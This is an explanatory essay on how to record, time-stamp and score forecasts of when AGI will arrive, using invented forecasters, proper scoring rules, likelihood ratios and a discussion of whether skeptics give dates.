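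*The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that people who ask for conditional forecasts often want to know about causes. A conditional forecast can give a different answer from a causal one. For example, governments might be most likely to halt training when AGI looks close. The futures without a pause would then include many in which progress had been slow, so Ines's 35% could be lower than the chance of AGI in a world where something had made a pause impossible. The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen at full technical speed, which is closer to the causal question. If governments or companies do slow AI development, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened at full speed.

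The measure a forecast relies on can also disappear. AI Digest asked forecasters for the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and the median answer was 40%. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework that April. The research institute Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, lists the question as not applicable. But Metaculus' version, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, asked whether OpenAI would have reported a score of High or higher by the end of the year. Read literally, the answer is no even without the category. A forecaster who gave 5% would want credit for that answer, but one who gave 90% would prefer to drop the question.

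Forecasters can avoid the argument by recording a replacement measure, or naming a person who will choose one. They can also declare the forecast void if the measure is discontinued, but this may distort their track record. If companies tended to drop categories just as their models approached the threshold, the void questions would mostly be ones that were likely to resolve "yes".

### The date and later changes

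The AI Digest survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, jumped from 2% to 24%. A forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 therefore meant a twentyfold rise if someone entered it on 1 December, but less than a doubling if they entered it in January. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, states in Planned Obsolescence that she made her entries on 13 December, so readers can tell that they came before the announcement. The AI Futures Project ranks the 138 people who answered before o3 separately from the 275 who answered after it.

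Recording the starting value also helps. The survey gave forecasters a figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by December OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the newer one.

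The survey question was about annualized revenue, the yearly rate at which money was coming in at the end of 2025, not the year's total. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant the annualized rate and two the full-year total, while the other 22 were vague. A sentence of reasoning next to each number would have shown which figure the person meant.

A record also needs a cutoff for late results. After Epoch AI published its analysis, the final 2025 score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, rose from 66.3% to 72.6%. A forecast of 70% therefore went from too high to too low.

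Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, and the record should keep their old numbers visible, with the date and reason for each change. Otherwise somebody who gave AGI 5% for ten years and 90% in the final week could show only the 90%. Changes to the question should be recorded the same way. Metaculus originally called its four-test question one about "Artificial General Intelligence" and later renamed it "weakly general AI". A person who answered under the old title may now appear to have been forecasting a lesser event.

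### Two vague claims written out in full

Suppose Ines, a believer, has been saying "AGI is just around the corner", and Tom, a skeptic, has been saying "AGI is nowhere in sight". They agree to forecast the same event, using a definition close to the one the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel.

| Part of the record | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A system on public sale outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | Same event |
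| Rules, source and judge | Fifteen named people, none of whom has published a forecast of this event, vote each January on the public evidence up to 31 December; eight votes settle it | Same panel |
| Probability by the end of 2028, 2030, 2040 and 2100 | 15%, 30%, 65%, 95% | 2%, 5%, 20%, 70% |
| Conditions | None on the figures above. Also: 35% by 2030 if governments don't halt the largest training runs for six months or more, 10% if they do, and 20% that they do | None |
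| If the measure disappears | Remaining panelists replace those who leave; if the whole panel dissolves, forecasts for later dates are void | Same rule |
| Date of writing | 7 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
| Changes | None yet; old figures stay visible | None yet; old figures stay visible |

Ines and Tom were both less certain than their slogans suggested. Ines thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and Tom thinks there is a 20% chance of it by 2040. They had to agree on fifteen people to write this down, but neither had to adopt the other's view of AI.

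### Proving when the record was written

The simplest time stamp is a public post, but its author may be able to edit or delete it. Saving a copy in a web archive helps because an independent organization then has the text and a record of when it was saved. A forecasting site such as Metaculus records when people make predictions and supplies the rules for judging them. Carlini gives people who answer his questions a permanent link to their answers and offers to email them a reminder each January from 2026 to 2030.

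Some forecasters want to keep a prediction private for a while, perhaps because they work at an AI company or fear influencing the result. They can use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's length. The same file always gives the same string, changing even one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash.

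The forecaster writes the full record, adds a long random string to the file, and publishes only the file's hash. Later, she publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare. She needs the random string because a short forecast is easy to guess. If the file contained only "AGI by 2030: 30%", a reader could hash that sentence with every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which result matched the published hash. She also has to keep the file unchanged, because even an extra space would change the hash.

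A matching hash proves that the file existed when the forecaster published the hash, but it doesn't show how many other files she hashed. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, so a dishonest forecaster could write a file for each set, publish the hashes in scattered places, and later reveal only the file that got everything right. Her readers would see a perfect record, which someone guessing at random would have only a 1-in-32 chance of achieving.

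A numbered public list closes this loophole. The forecaster publishes every hash in one place under her own name, numbered from 1, with a date on which she will open each file. She promises to count any file she doesn't open as a miss. If she opens number 7 and keeps the other 31 closed, everyone can see that she has left them out. She must also declare that forecasts outside the list don't count, or she could keep a second list under another name. A numbered list also works for forecasts made in the open. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links news to a numbered list of public claims about AI, with an archived copy of each news source, so a reader can look up the failures as easily as the successes.

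Relying on a hash alone would be unwise for forecasts that run to 2050 or 2100. *AI #197*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, reports that in late 2026 the US government and several technology companies urged a rapid move to newer kinds of cryptography after recent advances, the details of which were still unclear. A forecaster can also leave a sealed copy with someone both believers and skeptics trust.

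## How is a probability for a date scored?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a grade. Suppose two forecasters have agreed on a definition of AGI and on a judge. Forecaster A, a believer, gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030, and forecaster B, a skeptic, gives 5%.

Under a *proper* scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best grade for stating exactly what she believes. The simplest rule isn't proper. It measures the distance between the probability and the outcome, counting an arrival as 100% and no arrival as 0%, so if AGI doesn't arrive, A is off by 50 points and B by 5. This rule rewards exaggeration, because somebody who believes an event has a 30% chance expects to be off by 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42 points if she says 30%, but by only 30 points if she says 0%.

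### Two proper rules

Glenn Brier proposed the best-known proper rule in 1950, for weather forecasts. It squares the distance:

Brier score = (q − y)²

Here q is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, though some authors double the score or reverse its sign. A gets 0.25 whatever happens, because 50% is equally far from both outcomes. B gets 0.9025 if AGI arrives and 0.0025 if it doesn't.

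One line of algebra, which Aldous (2021) sets out in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows why squaring makes the rule proper. If the event has probability p and the forecaster writes down q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term on the right. The second term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so if she believes p she should write p. B, who believes 5%, expects a score of 0.0475 for saying so. He would expect 0.05 if he rounded down to 0%, and 0.07 if he said 20% to seem moderate.

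The logarithmic score, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln(q) if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't

Again, a lower score is better. The expected score is −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q). The slope is negative when q is below p, zero when they are equal and positive when q is above p, so the expected score is lowest when q = p.

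| | AGI arrives by the end of 2030 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, A (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, B (5%) | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| Log score, A | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Log score, B | 3.00 | 0.05 |

The two rules differ most for very confident forecasts. If AGI arrives, a skeptic who said 1% and one who said 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A skeptic who said 0% gets an infinite log score, which no number of good forecasts on other questions can offset. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares this skeptic to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

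Two proper rules can also rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave each event 30%, and another gave the first 2% and the second 99%. Their total Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.96, which makes the second forecaster slightly better, but their total log scores are 2.4 and 3.9, which makes the first much better. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, so the same forecasts could rank differently on each. Forecasters should therefore agree on the rule beforehand, along with the definition and the judge.

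Neither rule guarantees honesty from people who mainly want to come first. MacKay was leading his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting tournament with a few matches to go, so he replaced his own estimates with more cautious ones to protect his lead. Someone in third place has the opposite incentive, to submit extreme forecasts in the hope of catching up. A person who wants to be remembered for predicting the arrival of AGI, or for calling AI a bubble, has much the same incentive.

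### Comparing A and B directly

The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. Suppose A gave a 50% chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2030 and B gave 5%. If it arrives by then, the ratio is 50/5, or 10 in favor of A. If it doesn't, the ratio is 95/50, or 1.9 in favor of B. The difference between their log scores is the natural logarithm of this ratio. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, for example, the difference is 3.00 − 0.69, or about 2.3, which is the natural logarithm of 10.

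B gains little for being right because A had given "no AGI by 2030" an even chance, so she shouldn't lose much when it happens. Even somebody who gave AGI by 2030 a 0% chance would gain only a factor of 2 on her. If she had given it 90%, B would gain a factor of 9.5. By his own figures, B had a 95% chance of gaining a factor of 1.9 on A and a 5% chance of losing a factor of 10.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that A or B had the better forecast depends on the reader's earlier odds as well as the ratio. A reader who found A and B equally credible should favor A by 10 to 1 after an arrival, or B by 1.9 to 1 (about 66%) if 2030 ends without one. A reader who had thought B nine times as credible as A should favor A by only 10 to 9 after an arrival.

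### Quiet years

Now suppose that A and B forecast one year at a time. For every year that begins without AGI, A gives a 10% chance that it will arrive that year and B gives 1%. (These are new forecasts. At 10% a year, A's chance of an arrival in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is about 34%, not 50%.)

If AGI arrives in the first year, the ratio favors A by a factor of 10. If the year ends without AGI, the ratio favors B by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Each further year without AGI multiplies this by 1.1 again. Since 1.1²⁴ is about 9.8, it takes about 24 years without AGI to match the evidence from an arrival in the first year.

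| Quiet years so far | Ratio at that point | Ratio if AGI arrives the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even | 10 for A |
| 5 | 1.6 for B | 6.2 for A |
| 10 | 2.6 for B | 3.9 for A |
| 24 | 9.8 for B | About even |
| 40 | 45 for B | 4.5 for B |

A single quiet year, meaning one without AGI, is weak evidence against A because she also expected most years to be quiet. A skeptic who points to two such years has therefore shown almost nothing against her. A believer would still be wrong to say that quiet years are no evidence, since A's figures give 24 of them in a row a probability of about 8%, while B's give them 79%. A reader who had favored A by 10 to 1 at the start should by then consider the two about equally credible.

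The pace is slow because A spreads her probability thinly. Someone who gave AGI a 40% chance every year would lose to B by a factor of 1.65 in each year without AGI, and five such years would more than cancel a tenfold advantage.

No number of years without AGI can show that B's 1% was correct. Someone who gave AGI no chance would gain on him by a factor of about 1.01 in each of those years, until AGI arrived and gave her an infinite log score. A and B may also change their yearly figures because of AI news, even in a year without AGI. A judge would then use the figure each of them had on record when the year began.

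Multiplying the ratios is valid even though the years aren't independent, because each year's forecast is conditional on the event not having happened in earlier years. Adding up the yearly log scores therefore gives the same total as scoring the whole sequence of years at once. MacKay points out that no other score is consistent with conditional probability in this way.

### Scoring a whole timeline

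Ines and Tom, the invented believer and skeptic from earlier sections, each gave cumulative probabilities for four dates. Subtracting each figure from the next gives the probability they gave to the period between those two dates.

| When AGI arrives | Ines | Tom | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 15% | 2% | 7.5 for Ines |
| 2029–2030 | 15% | 3% | 5 for Ines |
| 2031–2040 | 35% | 15% | 2.3 for Ines |
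| 2041–2100 | 30% | 50% | 1.7 for Tom |
| Later or never | 5% | 30% | 6 for Tom |

When a forecast covers several periods, the log score still uses only the probability given to the period in which the event occurred, but the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability. In MacKay's football example, Brazil plays Ghana. One person gives 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins, and the first person gets the better Brier score even though the second gave that result more probability.

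Grading by period ignores how close a miss was. An arrival in January 2041 would count exactly like one in 2099. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which dates from a 1976 paper by James Matheson and Robert Winkler, takes distance into account:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ y})² dt

F(t) is the height of the forecaster's cumulative curve at date t, and y is the date when AGI arrives. The term in braces is 0 before AGI arrives and 1 from then on. As Waghmare and Ziegel explain, the CRPS is the sum of the Brier scores for "AGI by this date" over every possible date. The score is in years if t is in years. If somebody put all her probability on exactly 2036 and AGI arrived in 2040, her CRPS would be 4, while her log score would be infinite. So people who were right except for the timing get some credit under the CRPS, but the formula fixes the amount in advance.

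A rough version adds up the Brier scores that A and B, with their chances of 10% and 1% a year, get at the end of each of the first ten years. If AGI arrives in year one, A's total is 3.7 and B's is 9.0. If it arrives in year five, the totals are 1.6 and 5.2. A does better with year five because it is closer to her median, which is in year seven. If AGI doesn't arrive in the ten years, A gets 2.0 and B gets 0.04.

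### When the event hasn't happened yet

A judge who waits for AGI before grading anybody would never give credit to a skeptic who turned out to be right. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends with some patients still alive. They know these patients survived at least until the end of the study, but not how much longer they lived. Statisticians call this *right censoring*, and survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with it. Leaving out the survivors, or recording them as having died on the study's last day, would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

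Under the log score, if the event hasn't happened by the review date, the forecaster is scored on the probability she gave to "later than this date, or never". If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, A scores −ln(0.50) and B scores −ln(0.95), as in the first table. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other scores by cutting off the forecast at the same date as the observations, then applying an ordinary proper rule to what remains. The ten-year totals for A and B use this method. Improvising a rule is risky, since an earlier adaptation of the CRPS to survival data was not always proper.

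No formula can grade the part of a timeline that lies after the review date. Suppose two people both gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. One thinks that if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it will almost certainly arrive within the next five years. The other thinks that its absence would mean current methods have failed, and gives only 55% by 2100. A review at the end of 2030 must give them the same score, even though their forecasts for later years are very different.

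Jonkers and colleagues' result for random review dates also holds only if the timing of a review carries no hidden information about when the event will happen. A medical study breaks this condition if patients drop out because they are getting worse. In AI, somebody might call for a review whenever a new model disappoints, and forecasts would then tend to be graded at times that favor skeptics. Fixing the review dates in advance avoids this problem.

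### How many questions it takes

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and the frequency of a single event can only be 0% or 100%. A's forecast of 50% will look 50 points off whatever happens, even if 50% was right. Splitting it into yearly forecasts doesn't help much, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once. At the usual 5% significance level, nobody could reject A's forecast of 10% a year until 29 years had passed without AGI. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for testing calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

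It takes far fewer questions to choose between two people who disagree as sharply as A and B, but the arrival of AGI is only one question. If A said 50% and B said 5% on each of a series of unrelated questions, and 5% was correct each time, it would take about six questions on average to favor B by 20 to 1. If 50% was correct each time, it would take about four to favor A by as much.

When forecasters are closer in accuracy, the difference between their scores mostly reflects luck until they have answered many questions. Suppose one person always gives the exact probability and another is always 10 points off. By Aldous's formula, the second person's Brier score is worse by an average of 0.1², or 0.01, per question. On questions near 50%, chance typically moves the gap between their scores by about 0.1 either way. Over 100 questions, chance still moves the average gap by 0.1/√100, or 0.01,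 as much as the real difference. It takes roughly 780 such questions to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

A less accurate forecaster can get the better score by chance, so a better score on 50 or 100 questions does not prove greater skill. In Aldous's simulated tournaments of 100 questions, a forecaster whose typical error was 5 points smaller than a rival's got the better score about 75% of the time, and one with a 10-point advantage did so about 90% of the time. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a similar simulation by a Metaculus employee, compared a perfect forecaster with increasingly noisy ones. The noisiest had average Brier and log scores that were clearly worse in the long run, but still won about 8% of contests with 50 questions. A forecaster with half as much noise won about 24%.

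The winner of a large tournament may not be one of its most accurate forecasters. Aldous simulated 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 points, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The best contestants make nearly identical forecasts and get nearly identical scores. Less accurate contestants' forecasts vary more, and in a large field a few of them score better than the best by luck. The effect weakened when nobody in the field was close to perfect, and Aldous acknowledges that his model assumes independent errors, which real people don't have. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the winner of one AI forecasting contest as the best guide to AGI.

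Presidential elections are also rare. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) report in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that a forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly needs 24 of them, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. Distinguishing an ideal forecaster with 89% accuracy from one with 85% takes 2,588 years.

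Grimmer and colleagues show why using the results from all fifty states, or in AI asking dozens of smaller questions each year, helps less with this problem than it seems to. Forecasts about AI tend to succeed or fail together. If every pair of a forecaster's errors on N questions in the same year has a correlation of ρ, the questions carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five.

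Giving both forecasters the same questions helps, because a hard question then worsens both scores. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting systems, relies on this to compare models much more precisely than their separate scores would allow. Very small differences still require very large samples. *Foresight Arena* (2026), another such test, estimates that distinguishing AI forecasters from the market consensus would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions if their true advantage is as small as in its simulations.

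### Passing a test without knowing anything

Foster and Hart (2023) describe two people forecasting rain in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. The other says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since the second person says 50% and it rains on half of all days. But only the first person's forecasts help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The first person's Brier score is 0, and the second's is 0.25.

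The Brier score captures this difference because it is the sum of two parts. One measures calibration, and the other, *refinement*, measures how well the forecaster sorts events into likely and unlikely ones. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that every proper score splits in the same way, and they say that expertise lies in the sorting.

A forecaster can pass a calibration test on any sequence of events without knowing anything about them. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by treating forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster is predicting rain by a fixed rule, the opponent can make it rain whenever the rule gives less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so her forecasts are always badly off. But if she can choose her number partly at random, say between 49% and 51%, the opponent can't know which side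 of 50% it will fall on. She can then bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

The proof is relevant even if no AI forecaster is playing this game. A well-calibrated record shows that events a person called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time, but it is weak evidence that she knows much about AI. According to *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), many standard statistical tests of a single forecaster have the same weakness, though some possible tests do not.

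Comparing forecasters with each other works better. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that when one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on their reputations can identify the informed expert within a fixed time. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) explains that the uninformed expert may escape detection only if his forecasts are close to the informed one's, in which case it hardly matters whom people listen to. It also derives essentially the likelihood ratio from three reasonable requirements for any comparison of two forecasters.

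*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes checking each person's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. For A and B, that would mean collecting all the questions on which A said 50% and B said 5%. If about half of those events happened, A knew something that B didn't, and if about one in twenty happened, B knew something that A didn't. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes this test, while a pretender fails it in all but a few special cases.

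These theorems assume a long series of forecasts, and the strongest also assume that one of the forecasters being compared knows the true probabilities. AGI's arrival is a single event, and A and B may both be badly wrong about it. The likelihood ratio can still show which of them was less wrong.

### Beating a forecast of no change

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every day gets an average Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. In a town where it rains half the time, a forecaster who says 50% every day gets 0.25. The first forecaster has a much better (lower) score, although neither knows anything beyond the local climate.

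A *skill score* corrects for this by comparing the forecaster with a simple baseline:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. Weather forecasters often use the historical frequency as the baseline. For AI, a natural baseline is the forecast that next year will be like this year and AGI won't arrive.

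That baseline is very hard to beat until the year AGI arrives. Suppose it gives AGI a 2% chance each year, and judges add up yearly Brier scores. After ten years without AGI, B, who gives it 1% each year, has a skill of 0.75, and A, who gives it 10%, has a skill of −24. If AGI then arrives in the eleventh year, A's skill rises to about 0.06 and B's falls to about −0.02. If the baseline gave AGI no chance, its score after ten years without AGI would be zero, and the skill formula would divide by zero.

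For measures that move every year, a "nothing changes" baseline can repeat either last year's score or last year's gain. Suppose the best score on some AI test rose from 20% to 40% last year, a forecaster predicts 50% for this year, and the result is 55%. She is off by 5 points. Her skill is 0.67 against the baseline that repeats last year's score, which is off by 15, but 0 against the one that repeats last year's gain, which gives 60% and is also off by 5. Believers tend to treat a continuing trend as the default and skeptics are more likely to expect it to flatten, so they should agree on the baseline before the results come in.

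However, MacKay warns that dividing by the baseline to get a skill score also rescales the effect of a forecaster's own errors, and he concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across different sets of events. A believer scored on questions about test scores and a skeptic scored on questions about the economy can't be ranked against each other unless they also answer the same questions.

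## Do believers name dates while skeptics do not?

Skeptics who volunteer an opinion often leave out the year, so believers are partly right when they complain that only their side gives the numbers needed to compare forecasters' scores. But many skeptics name a year when asked, a few publish dated lists unprompted, and some prominent believers refuse to name a date. Whether a skeptic names a date also depends on what they are skeptical about.

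### Five kinds of skeptical claim

Nobody seems to have counted how often each kind of claim comes with a date, so the last column of this table is a rough judgment.

| Claim | Typical wording | Does it carry a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | "Machines will never think like people" | No, and it doesn't need one |
| Not by a given year | "No AGI before 2030" | Yes |
| Not by this method | "Language models won't get us there" | Rarely |
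| No large economic effect | "AI will be one more office tool" | Sometimes |
| The industry will collapse | "It's a bubble" | Rarely |

Anyone who literally means "never" is forecasting 0% for every year, which is a very strong commitment. The physicist Enrico Fermi made a softer claim of this kind. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) reports that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first such reaction. The same essay reports that Wilbur Wright did name a date. He told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

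Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The magazine Alliancy reported this in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). His claim is about method, so he could be right even if AGI arrives in 2030 by another route.

A claim about the economy needs both a size and a time period. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer offered Alexander, a blogger, a three-year bet.

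The claim that the AI industry will collapse is more about investors than about the technology. Shares in internet companies crashed in 2000, but internet use kept growing. A crash is also unusually hard to date, because investors who saw one coming would sell at once and make it happen sooner.

### What happens when somebody asks for a year

The most quoted evidence of expert skepticism is a survey result that includes no date for AGI. AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. 475 people responded, about a fifth of them students and two-thirds of them based mainly in universities. Of those who answered the question about AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*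 reported this as a finding about large language models, but the question covered every current approach.

Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. A researcher who expects a new method to succeed in 2029 and one who expects it in 2129 could both have said "unlikely". But the questionnaire didn't include a year, so the result can't show that skeptics avoid giving one.

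When a survey question includes a year, most people answer it. In the fall of 2023 Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University, asked experts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of the 231 who answered its questions about AGI, 49% thought it unlikely, 45% thought it likely, and only 6% said they didn't know. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions that 2,778 AI researchers made that October. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, so many of the researchers who gave numbers must have been skeptics who thought it unlikely within ten years.

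Yudkowsky doubts that such answers mean much. He points to the 2016 survey of AI researchers, in which the date for machines doing every occupation was more than 70 years later than the date for machines doing every task. He concludes that the researchers were giving estimates they had no way to make. Readers of his essay offered another explanation. The people who gave the later date had first dated the automation of four occupations, and then of one they expected to take especially long to automate. Staying consistent with those answers pushed them towards a very late year for all occupations.

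His main evidence is a story about a conference panel. Most of the well-known AI researchers on it had agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that also appear in Metaculus' four-part test. AI systems were then getting 50% to 60% of them right, and the panelist was confident that they wouldn't reach 80% or 90% within two years. An unexpected breakthrough came a few months later, but it still fell short of 80%.

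Yudkowsky argues that anyone who can tell what will be impossible in ten years should have easier two-year predictions ready. This doesn't quite follow. Suppose AGI needs ten separate abilities, and a researcher gives each an 80% chance of appearing within ten years. If they are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. She could then be 89% confident that AGI won't arrive in that time without being confident that any single ability won't. (Real abilities tend to arrive together, which would raise the 11%.)

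The panelists also had a reason to hesitate that was unrelated to their forecasts. Yudkowsky himself mentions that Demis Hassabis was in the room, and the panelists knew he might have DeepMind do whatever they named. Although this is one partisan's account of one panel, it fairly illustrates how much harder it is to name a specific task AI will fail at than to say "decades".

### Dates that the records missed

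Some skeptics named dates that compilers of predictions did not count. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (2015) reports that the collection of AI predictions analyzed by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala listed the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil only, though both men had taken a position on the same date. The collection also included a group of people who had apparently chosen between AI within 70 years, much later, or never. Its compilers recorded the first answer as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the other two.

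Better record-keeping would fix those errors, but some skeptics never make a forecast that could be recorded. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century and each write a book about the year 2050. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five may not, because they are writing about a world without it. If they don't, a reader who collected dates from the books would find a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten writers is about 2050.

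There are other reasons to expect early dates to dominate. People who expect AI within ten years have more reason to worry about it in public than people who expect it in a hundred, and publishers prefer alarming books. People also like to say what they think others don't already believe, which favors very early and very late dates over unremarkable ones in the middle.

Surveys should suffer less from these selection effects, because people who agree to take a survey generally answer the questions they are given. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and found that the median date in the statements was earlier, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate.

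That comparison can't detect a bias that surveys share. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into AI research, and that the most optimistic of them choose to work on AGI. In the same collection, the median AGI researcher's date was about two decades earlier than the median for other AI researchers. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than even the AGI researchers, and the remaining outsiders gave later dates than the AI researchers, though both samples were small. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, and most surveys questioned the same two groups. AI Impacts therefore suspects that published forecasts are too early by decades overall, but it concedes that the researchers may know more than outsiders. Its figures predate today's chatbots, so the gaps may be quite different now.

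### Skeptics with dates, believers without

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who sat on AAAI's panel, has kept a public list of dated predictions since 2018. Lunt writes in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that he had imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 about how wrong the scenario *AI 2027* had been, then realized this wouldn't count unless he published his own predictions first. He listed about twenty, all for the end of 2027.

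Some of his predictions are easy to check. He expects the market for AI companions to at least double, and he predicts that by July 2027 nobody will be making games of 2025 quality in a single month. Others, such as "Nothing particularly scary happens", leave a lot of room for argument, and none has a probability attached. His main reason for doubt is that he thinks superintelligent AI won't arrive until developers abandon the current design of language models, and he doesn't say when that might happen.

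Yudkowsky, whom most readers would call a believer, has avoided dates. In his 2017 essay, he argued that people can rarely predict with confidence when a big development will happen if it is more than a year or two away. Ajeya Cotra's model had estimated roughly 2050, and in a later forum exchange he summed up his response to her as "You don't know, I don't know". He added that if people insisted on knowing whether her dates were too early or too late, they were too late.

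A critic replied that Yudkowsky had given dates by implication, through a bet about 2030 and a posted remark about children not living to see kindergarten. The critic thought these implied a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI that could destroy humanity. If such AI came after 2037, the critic argued, Cotra's stated forecast would have done better than Yudkowsky's implied one.

It is fair to hold Yudkowsky to the direction he stated, but not to a median inferred from bets and gloomy remarks. A bet shows only that somebody found certain odds acceptable, and a gloomy remark shows even less. Readers who infer a median from such hints can easily choose one that suits them, whether the author is a believer or a skeptic.

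Even a believer who names a year may not be predicting that AGI will arrive then. One of the people behind *AI 2027* said in the same exchange that it was a scenario set in a plausible year, perhaps the most likely one, and never a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. Someone could give 2027 a 12% chance, more than any other single year, and still think it 88% likely that AGI would arrive in another year or never.

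### Reasons for not giving a number

deBoer argues that people who make extraordinary claims bear the burden of proof. He will take drastic effects seriously when somebody can show them to him, and until then he thinks the safest assumption is that tomorrow will be mostly like today. He recalls the wild predictions that esteemed scientists made about the Human Genome Project. On this view a skeptic doesn't owe anyone a forecast, because he is only declining to accept somebody else's.

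Bayes' rule supports much of this. A reader who gives a claim a 1% chance, then sees evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, should raise that chance to only about 9%. So someone who starts out very doubtful is right to remain doubtful after one impressive demonstration.

But that calculation starts from 1%, which a skeptic could write down. The assumption that tomorrow will be like today also gets weaker over longer periods. If a drastic change had a 2% chance each year, a person who ruled it out would be right 98% of the time for the coming year but only about 55% of the time for the next thirty years.

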